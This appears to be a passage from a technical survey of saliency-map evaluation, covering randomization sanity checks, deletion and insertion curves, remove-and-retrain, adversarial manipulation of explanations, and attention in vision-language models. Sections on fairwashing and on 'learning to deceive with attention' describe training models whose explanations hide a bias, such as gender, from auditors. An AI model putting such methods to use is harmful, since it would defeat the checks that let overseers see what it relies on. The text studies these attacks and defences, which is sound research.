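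A filter is active only where it resembles the patch of picture beneath it, in the sense that their dot product is positive. Adding up the active filters therefore tends to redraw the patch. This works even for random filters. If the weights *w* come from a standard normal distribution, the filters that respond to a patch *x* contribute on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x > 0]\,\big] = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

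which is a scaled copy of the patch. The upper layers determine only how strongly each copy counts. Nie and colleagues had already concluded from a theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, and Adebayo and colleagues read their own results the same way.

### Whether the task produced the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a map should depend on the model but doubt that these experiments show which methods fail. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network's output also changes when the digit changes, so an accurate map could highlight the digit for both networks. The two maps would then look alike because of the picture, not because of a flaw in the method. Many ImageNet photographs also contain one object in the centre.

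They describe the problem as confounding. The choice of task affects which model someone trains and also which pictures they test it on, so one task cannot isolate the effect of the model. Their remedy is to average over several tasks *t* to which the picture *x* could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

On ordinary digit recognition, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same saliency map for a trained model as for a random one. A large difference between the two maps on any other task would be enough to show that the map can depend on the model.

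Yona and Greenfeld built such tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's map. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit pictures, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Each network's map highlighted the object that network was trained to identify.

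They also put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The trained network's maps for this pair marked only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from a network trained on ImageNet but not on the new task, marked both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both showed this difference.

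This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned. It also fits the reconstruction argument, because upper layers can erase a whole region from the map by sending no positive signal to it. But the evidence is a set of example maps, judged by eye to be different, from tasks with one obviously irrelevant object. The result does not help the doctor with the X-ray, because that map would have looked the same with a random network.

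### What randomization leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between the results of two tests of saliency methods. When they randomized the weights of three ImageNet networks from the top layer down, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients. They also replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On that test, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than the three gradient methods.

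One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches with equal averages, and leaving out some small constants, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where *σ*ₐ² and *σ*_B² are the variances of the scores in each patch and *σ*ₐ_B is their covariance. If both variances are 1, two maps with a covariance of 0.6 have an SSIM of 0.6, while two unrelated maps have an SSIM of 0. A method that drew fresh random static every time would get a perfect result. Gradients in deep rectified networks resemble noise in their statistics, so part of their advantage may come from being noisy.

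Randomizing a network's upper layers also leaves much of its behaviour intact, and Binder and colleagues give three reasons why. One is that if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, so an accurate map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs of the same size, and the inputs in one group are ten times as strong as those in the other. When the strong group pushes the unit upward, there is only about a 3% chance that the weak group pushes it up more. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the network VGG-16 and randomized the rest. Maps from relevance propagation still highlighted a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, but not a lake or some grass.

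Skip connections preserve even more. They add a layer's input to its output, so random weights affect only one part of the sum. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers in ResNet-34, which has such connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. An accurate saliency map should therefore change little as well.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods by the size of the effect. They acknowledge that their blurring test also has weaknesses, because a picture with blurred patches is not a natural picture. The blurring results show that a high score on the weight test is a poor reason to prefer a method, though they do not establish that guided backpropagation is the better method.

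### Later versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test in two ways. One was to average each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture before comparing it, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

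Their other version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy *ξ*, which is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *e* is the original map, *ê* the map from the random network, and *p* the share of scores in each bin. If 90% of the original map's scores fall in a bin near zero and 10% in a second bin, its entropy is 0.33. If randomization splits the scores equally between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and *q* is about 1.1.

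By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. The maps from all ten methods changed when the weights became random, so every method passed if any change counts as a pass. Hedström and colleagues also included maps of random numbers, which should rank last. These random maps usually ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture) or a form of relevance propagation.

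The entropy version can't detect when scores only change places, because entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If the bright tenth of a map moved from the street sign to the sky, *q* would be 0, even though the two maps would share no bright pixels. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each version behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

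The original procedure is still used. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it to maps that show why a network places two inputs, such as a bee and a fly, close together or far apart. Randomizing four layers cumulatively, from the top or the bottom, produced maps whose correlations with the original were between −0.18 and 0.30, low enough to pass the test. Randomizing the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The method may fail to capture what this layer does, or the layer may matter little to the network. Measuring how much the network's output changed would help to tell which.

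Transformers raise the same difficulty because they have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block. Vision-language models have a further problem, because randomizing from the top down would destroy the language model long before reaching the image encoder. The encoder would still respond to lettering and outlines as it had learned to, and a saliency map could still show those responses. Randomizing from the bottom up, or randomizing all the weights at once, should give a clearer result.

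In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) avoid the question by building a transformer whose map is part of its calculation. The tokens for different image patches never exchange information. A single summary token collects a contribution from each of them, and the score for a class is the sum of these contributions. The map shows the terms of that sum, so it necessarily depends on the weights. The resulting model is somewhat less accurate, and the method does not help explain ordinary models.

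### What a pass or a failure shows

If randomizing the weights changes which pixels the output depends on but the saliency map stays the same, the map does not show what the output depends on. Passing this test is far from enough to establish that a map is accurate, because random static passes easily. A map can also respond to the weights and still mark the wrong pixels, and a map that someone has deliberately altered can still pass.

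A failure means the map would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing, so for that network and that kind of picture, the map is not evidence of what the network learned. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, adds that a failure does not prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general. For some combinations of method and task, the network's structure alone can produce a convincing map.

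*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) studies models that draw boxes around things, and uses a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to explain the position of a box's edges. The resulting maps fail the weight test for one detector, Faster R-CNN, but pass it for others. A user would have to run the test on their own detector to know whether its maps pass.

A failure also doesn't show that the highlighted pixels are unimportant. Guided backpropagation might outline a street sign for both the trained network and the random one, even though the trained network's output might depend on the sign. Testing that requires changing the sign while keeping the network the same.

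### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores that many later papers use. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they wanted to avoid judging maps by whether they highlight the object a person would pick.

To compute the deletion score, a program removes pixels, most important first, and records the probability of the model's original answer after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, the program starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first. The probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

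Suppose a photograph has four equal parts: the street sign, the bakery's shopfront, the road and the sky. One map ranks them in that order, and another ranks them in reverse. The table shows invented probabilities of the answer "Mill Lane" as we remove or add parts.

| Test and order | Start | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, sign first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
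| Deletion, sky first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, sign first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, sky first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Each area is the average height of the curve when its points are joined with straight lines. In the first row, the four segments have average heights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area is their mean, 0.25. The map that ranks the sign first performs best on both tests.

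The RISE method draws a map by covering a picture with thousands of random masks. A pixel's importance is the average score the model gives when that pixel is visible. In one photograph of a flock of sheep, a classifier identified a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE matched or beat other methods on their scores for evaluating maps. This is partly to be expected, because those scores are based on masking, as RISE is.

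The shape of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a spread-out map brings in more secondary evidence early. If one model gives every answer half the probability that another does, its areas are half as large, however good its maps are. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each model's average curve by its highest and lowest values before comparing areas.

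### Pictures unlike any in training

Deletion and insertion both show a model pictures unlike those it was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a program adds an oval region to a plain grey canvas, the classifier may label the result a balloon. The probability of the original answer then depends on the shape of the visible region as well as its contents.

Every way of removing a pixel has some drawback of this kind. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred picture, which avoids sharp artificial outlines. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real picture. But the later steps move far from it, and they also count toward the area under the curve.

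In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall occurred because the original network had not been trained on such pictures, rather than because the missing pixels held essential information.

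So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information for most pictures, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen pictures like these. Retraining recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy. Much of the drop in a steep deletion curve may therefore occur because the altered pictures are unfamiliar to the network. A fair comparison needs at least a test that deletes the same number of random pixels, although deleting random pixels disturbs a network differently from deleting solid regions.

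### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a general test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The test replaces the pixels ranked highest in each training and test picture's saliency map with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They ran the test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and trained five networks each time.

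Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary between noisy copies of the image.

A low score on ROAR does not necessarily mean that a map misdescribes the original network, because ROAR measures the accuracy of other networks, trained on altered pictures. Suppose every photograph of Mill Lane shows both the street sign and the bakery, and the original network uses only the sign. A perfect map marks the sign. After someone removes the sign from every picture, a new network learns to use the bakery and does just as well. ROAR would count the map as a failure, even though it correctly described the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge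 that the networks differ and that accuracy may stay high until every redundant source of information is gone. They suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how much the question changes. Each example has 16 features, given by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

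The label *y* depends only on *z*. The vector **a** is nonzero only for the first four features, so only those contain *z*. All 16 features share the noise *η*, in proportions given by **d**, and each has a little noise *ε* of its own. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they reached the four informative features. They take this as proof that testing without retraining can make a worthless ranking look good.

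The formula allows another interpretation, because a feature that contains only noise can still be useful to a model. If one feature is *z* + *η* and another is *η*, the best way to find *z* is to subtract the second from the first. A linear model trained on all 16 features will use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the shared noise, so removing them harms that model. After retraining, a new model can cancel the noise using differences among the four informative features. Both results are correct, but the first is about which features the original model uses, and the second is about which features a model needs.

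*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. ROAR suits someone who wants to know which pixels carry information about a class, but finding out why a particular network answered "Mill Lane" requires testing that network.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies it to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than either, and slightly better than the paper's own method until that method's maps were smoothed, which removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called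 ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the content of scattered missing pixels can be inferred from the pixels around them, which are also lost when a solid region is removed.

Training on masked pictures has a similar effect when researchers use this training to make saliency maps. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained one network to mask the pictures that another network classified. When they kept retraining the classifier on masked pictures, the error in locating objects fell from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they warn that the resulting maps show what any classifier could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

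Changing the lettering on the street sign avoids both difficulties, because the photograph still resembles the images the network was trained on and the network itself is unchanged. But someone must first suspect that the lettering matters, and a saliency map can prompt that suspicion even if it fails every test described here.

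## Can the map change while the answers stay the same?

Some researchers randomize a network's weights to change what it does, then check whether its saliency map changes too. Others keep the network's answers the same and check whether the map also stays the same, which it often doesn't. They have changed the map by altering how a picture is stored, by slightly altering the picture itself, and by altering the network. A changed map isn't always false, however, because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons.

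### Changing how pixels are stored

A computer can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on handwritten digits stored on the first scale, then made a copy that reads the second. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the pixels *x* by weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. If every picture shifts by *m*, a new constant cancels the shift exactly:

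$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients, and a person would see the same digit in both cases. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but input times gradient gave different maps because a pixel with a value of 0 can't receive a score. Those pixels are the black background on the first scale and the white strokes on the second.

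Relevance propagation also failed, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Zeros represent a black picture on one scale and a white picture on the other, so the method compares the digit with a different blank picture on each scale. A baseline that is black on both scales solved the problem for a constant shift. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. Shifting the baseline along with the picture would have prevented this, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The problem arises when researchers choose the baseline's numbers without checking what picture they represent.

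### Small changes to the picture

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for people to see. The maps changed a lot, while the label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighting moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps changed too. *eXIAA* (2025) also finds that confidence was much more stable than the maps on ImageNet.

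Even with random noise of the same size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, though the overall shape of the maps remained much the same. The ranking of individual pixels is therefore unreliable even when nobody is trying to alter it, but moving the highlighting to another object takes a deliberately chosen change.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose in advance what the new map would show. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods, including guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, on 100 photographs each, and the classification never changed.

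### Why a small change can flip a map

Suppose a photograph shows two street signs, and the network's score for "Mill Lane" is simply the legibility of the clearer sign:

$$f(x, y) = \max(x, y)$$

If the left sign has legibility *x* = 1.01 and the right sign *y* = 1, the score is 1.01. The gradient is 1 for the left sign and 0 for the right, so the map shows only the left sign. If the left sign becomes slightly less legible and the right slightly more, so that *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.01, the score is still 1.01, but the map shows only the right sign. The integrated gradients map with a baseline of zero would flip as well, because the clearer sign stays clearer along the whole path.

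A network with rectified units can compute this function exactly, as *y* + max(0, *x* − *y*). The output of any such network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and its slope is constant within a piece but jumps at a crease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this is why a gradient map can change abruptly while the prediction barely changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for smooth networks. Take two nearby pictures *p* and *q* with the same output, and let *d*(*p*, *q*) be the length of the shortest path between them along which the output stays constant. If *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

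$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q)$$

where *λ* measures how sharply the surface of constant output curves. A crease has unlimited curvature, so the bound gives a rectified network no protection.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that large pictures make the problem worse. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of *d* inputs, with weights of equal size and a weight vector of length 1. Changing each input by *ε* can then change the sum by *ε*√*d*, which is 28*ε* for a digit of 784 pixels and 388*ε* for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A single such unit can't change which pixels the map highlights, because its gradient always points in the same direction and only its size changes. That requires several units with different weights, which deep networks have.

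In the example with two signs, the gradient is correct both times. It shows which sign would change the score if altered slightly, and that sign does switch. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that their maps correctly show the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the sensitivity itself changes abruptly. But someone who reads the first map as showing that the answer depends on the left sign would be misled, because removing that sign lowers the score only from 1.01 to 1.

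### Same answers, different slopes

Maps can also differ because the data don't determine all of a model's slopes. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's income and taxes, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. One model uses income as the score, and another uses 2.5 times taxes. Both give every applicant the same score, but their gradients with respect to income and taxes are (1, 0) and (0, 2.5). Adding any nonzero multiple of 0.4 × income − taxes to either model would change its gradient without changing any applicant's score, because that quantity is zero for everyone.

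*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this example in which the model also discriminates by gender. Its weights are 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes. Adding 1,000 times the zero quantity changes them to 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. No decision changes, but a map of the weights now seems to show that only money matters. The weight on gender is still 0.9, and the two financial terms almost cancel, together contributing just 0.1 times the applicant's income. Changing only the recorded gender would still reveal the discrimination.

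Pictures offer far more freedom than a bank's three columns. Let *D* be the number of pixels and *d* the number of independent ways in which real pictures vary. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any chosen map, another function exists that gives the same output on all the data and has nearly the chosen gradient map. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between its map and the chosen one is at most

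$$\frac{d}{D}$$

If pictures of 784 pixels varied in only 20 ways, the limit would be about 0.026. The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that training can find it, so Anders and colleagues also trained networks on digits, clothing and small photographs. The maps from these networks closely resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

A new map may correctly describe a new model. If the tax rate fell to 30%, the score based on taxes would fall by a quarter and the score based on income would not change. The models' gradients correctly predict this difference, even though both models gave the same answer for every past applicant.

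### When the new map is wrong

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tested whether a network with an altered map had also changed what it relied on. They retrained three large ImageNet classifiers to produce different maps, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Some of the new maps highlighted the border of every picture. In VGG19, retraining with relevance propagation swapped the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in about 95% of test pictures. The same swap almost never worked in DenseNet121. They could also alter Grad-CAM maps, although Grad-CAM passes the test with random weights.

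Heo and colleagues tested one altered DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of each picture, starting with those a map ranked most important, and measuring the damage to the prediction. When they used the *original* network's map, the damage was almost equal for the original and altered networks. When they used the altered network's map, the damage was less than when they chose parts at random. The altered network therefore seems to have kept relying on the same regions, although its new map highlighted different ones.

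This is better evidence against a map than a change in the map alone. As in any removal test, the disturbed pictures differ from the training pictures, but the comparison with random parts makes it unlikely that this difference alone explains the result. However, the evidence covers only one of the altered networks.

### Low attention to words that matter

Attention maps can be wrong in the same way. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers to put very little attention on words the classifiers needed. These models computed the misleading weights themselves, whereas Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights into models that were already trained.

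The first task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. The second was to identify a person's gender, with labels based entirely on pronouns. In the third, each film review came with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the models learned to put little attention on the review. The table gives accuracy, then the share of attention on the words in question.

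| Model and task | Accuracy with those words removed | Ordinary training | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.001% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| BERT, film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |

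The gender task is the clearest case, because the recurrent model would be right less than two thirds of the time without pronouns, so its perfect score shows that it still used them. Accuracy doesn't always hold up, though. On the film reviews, the recurrent model lost 16 percentage points.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the information still got through. The recurrent model copied it to the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler model, which can't pass information between words, gave the pronouns much longer vectors, which offset their small weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector should help expose the effect of the longer vectors, but it wouldn't reveal what the recurrent model had copied to other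 words.

They then showed biographies with highlighted words to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. Both models used gender and were about 96% accurate, but the students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the altered attention. The students rated the altered highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4), probably because it still marked sensible words such as "medicine". Attention from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also hid the influence of gender, but it usually fell on a single uninformative word, and the students gave it the lowest possible rating. Three people are too few to show how often others would be misled. Still, a model's owner could use such methods to hide a bias from an outside auditor, so a map the owner provides is weak evidence of fairness.

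### Smoothing and projection

If creases make maps unstable, rounding them off should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replace max(0, *z*) with a smooth curve when they compute the map:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller *β* gives a gentler curve. With *β* = 1, the map for the two street signs changes only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), and both signs show up in both photographs. On real pictures, a *β* of around 1 largely recovered the original maps, and deliberate attempts to alter the smoothed maps were much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. It also made altered networks harder to produce. Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-five accuracy (the share of pictures with the right label among the network's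 five best guesses) before SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly different.

The disadvantage of smoothing is that the map describes a different function. In the example, the smoothed score is 1.70 instead of 1.01. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) smoothed the units of a trained ResNet-50. Its maps became more stable than with any other method they tried, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by using the original network for the answers and the smoothed one only for the maps. Those maps could then come from a network that can't do the task, so it would be sensible to check how well the smoothed network classifies before trusting them.

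Anders and colleagues propose projection instead, which keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the bank example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2.5) both become (0.86, 0.34). Projection removed most of the alterations from their networks' maps, and training a network to alter the projected maps directly worked much less well. But estimating the directions from the data took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small CIFAR10 photographs, and they describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

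The projected map shows how the score varies among actual applicants, but it also hides whether the model uses income or taxes. That difference would matter as soon as the tax rate changed.

### Results on transformers

Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a defence that needs less computation by changing how the network is trained. They argue that a larger learning rate, which means larger training steps, makes a network learn functions that curve less. They measure sensitivity as the largest change they can cause in a map by slightly changing the picture, with a penalty if the output changes too. Scores run from 0 to about 2. In ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduced average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. In ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy rose from 67% to 73%.

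Those figures are for gradient maps. The same training often did not help attention maps, and it made some less stable. With two tokens, softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is the difference between their scores. The weight stays between 0.475 and 0.525 if *s* can only move between −0.1 and 0.1, but nearly all the attention can switch from one token to the other if *s* can move between −5 and 5. Larger learning rates tend to allow larger scores, which let attention become more concentrated and shift further.

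When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, the training helped attention maps as well. But that change rules out reusing the weights of existing pretrained models. The researchers also trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets, so it isn't known whether a similar approach would help large pretrained models.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) altered images given to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP makes its prediction from one summary vector for the whole image, while the paper's map compares the text with a separate vector for each patch, so either can change without the other. In one photograph, the highlighting moved from a bench to a wall while the prediction remained "bench".

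Their averages are less dramatic. They divided the number of patches ranked highest both before and after the change by the number ranked highest at either time. The result was between 0.45 and 0.87 across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, so roughly 62% to 93% of the top patches stayed the same. When they left out the part of their method that redirects the map, the overlap fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.72, so the maps may have been reacting to small changes in general.

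Babadi and Karimipour also report that no class's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. But in their comparison, other attacks changed the predicted class while changing no probability by more than 0.0061. Small changes in probability therefore don't prove that the answer stayed the same, although it did under their method in the two cases they compared with those attacks.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds curvature information to token attributions for language models. When the researchers added small random noise to the tokens' vectors in Phi-3 medium, HETA's scores varied less than those of the comparison methods. Stability under random noise is useful, but it doesn't show how the scores would respond to a deliberate change, and a method that gave every token the same score would also be perfectly stable.

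### Networks that nobody has altered

Ordinary training also leaves a network's slopes undetermined in directions where the data don't vary. Anders and colleagues describe these slopes as "essentially chosen at random", which would explain why maps of ordinary networks look less noisy once they are projected out. Two ordinarily trained networks could therefore give the same answers but have different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw attention vary in this way on some tasks when they changed only the random starting point.

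*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that classifiers that measure similarity in their data differently can perform about equally well even though their explanations are not interchangeable. Some of the differences in explanation may be genuine, since classifiers with similar overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases.

These results don't show that ordinary maps are usually wrong. Heo's and Pruthi's networks produced misleading maps because the researchers trained them to, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its attention off the words it needs. In the gender task, where pronouns alone determined the labels, the ordinary recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns, so its map was a good guide to what the answer depended on.

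The altered models show that a word can affect the answer even when it gets almost no attention. To rule this out for a particular model, someone needs to know how the model was trained or test it directly, for instance by changing "Ms." to "Mr." in a biography and running the model again.

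## Does looking in the right place go with answering correctly?

A model can attend to the right part of a picture and still answer wrongly, as Yang and colleagues' network did in many of its mistakes. In 2025, two groups found the same pattern in vision-language models. One concluded that the models could not make out small details, and the other that they perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

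### Attention to small text

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on 4,370 questions about text in photographs, taken from the TextVQA dataset. They grouped the questions by how much of the picture the relevant text occupies: less than 0.5% (small), up to 5% (medium), or more (large). LLaVA-1.5 cuts a picture into 576 patches, so small text covers fewer than three of them. They then cropped a square around the text, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original picture. The table shows accuracy without and with the crop.

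| Model | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1%, 55.8% | 19.6%, 52.0% | 36.3%, 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4%, 70.0% | 47.7%, 65.4% | 50.7%, 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4%, 70.4% | 65.1%, 75.5% | 68.6%, 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8%, 75.6% | 72.8%, 81.3% | 69.2%, 71.7% |

A model might do badly on small text because it can't find the text or because it can't read it. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues measured relative attention. They took the attention *A* from the position where the answer begins to each patch of the picture *x*, and divided it by the attention to the same patch under a general instruction *q′*, "Write a general description of the image.":

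$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

Suppose a patch of blank wall gets 8% of the attention under both prompts, while a patch of the street sign gets 2% when the question is about the sign and 0.5% otherwise. The wall's relative attention is 8/8 = 1 and the sign's is 2/0.5 = 4, so a raw map would highlight the wall, but a map of relative attention would highlight the sign.

The attention ratio is the total relative attention inside the box around the correct text, divided by the average total for all boxes of that size in the picture. A ratio of 1 means no preference for the text. Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio in four open models. The average was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They conclude that the models attend to the right place and that their problem is perception.

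The ratio supports a weaker claim than that. Relative attention measures how much the question changes the attention to a patch, and in the example the sign gets only a quarter as much attention as the wall. The ratio is also an average, so it can exceed 1 even if the model attends elsewhere on many questions. But since the ratio is similar for right and wrong answers, failing to find the text probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

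There is better evidence that the model's attention contains useful information about location. When Zhang and colleagues used relative attention to choose an extra crop of the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. Crops chosen with three separate vision tools raised it by at most 1.6 points, so an extra crop alone does not explain the improvement.

On the high-resolution pictures in V\*-Bench, attention-guided crops raised accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%. These pictures are so large that shrinking them to the model's input size can erase the relevant object. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut each picture into blocks and measured relative attention in each block. Without that step, accuracy reached only 47.6%, which suggests that the model also had trouble finding the object in very large pictures.

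### Attention to evidence in wrong answers

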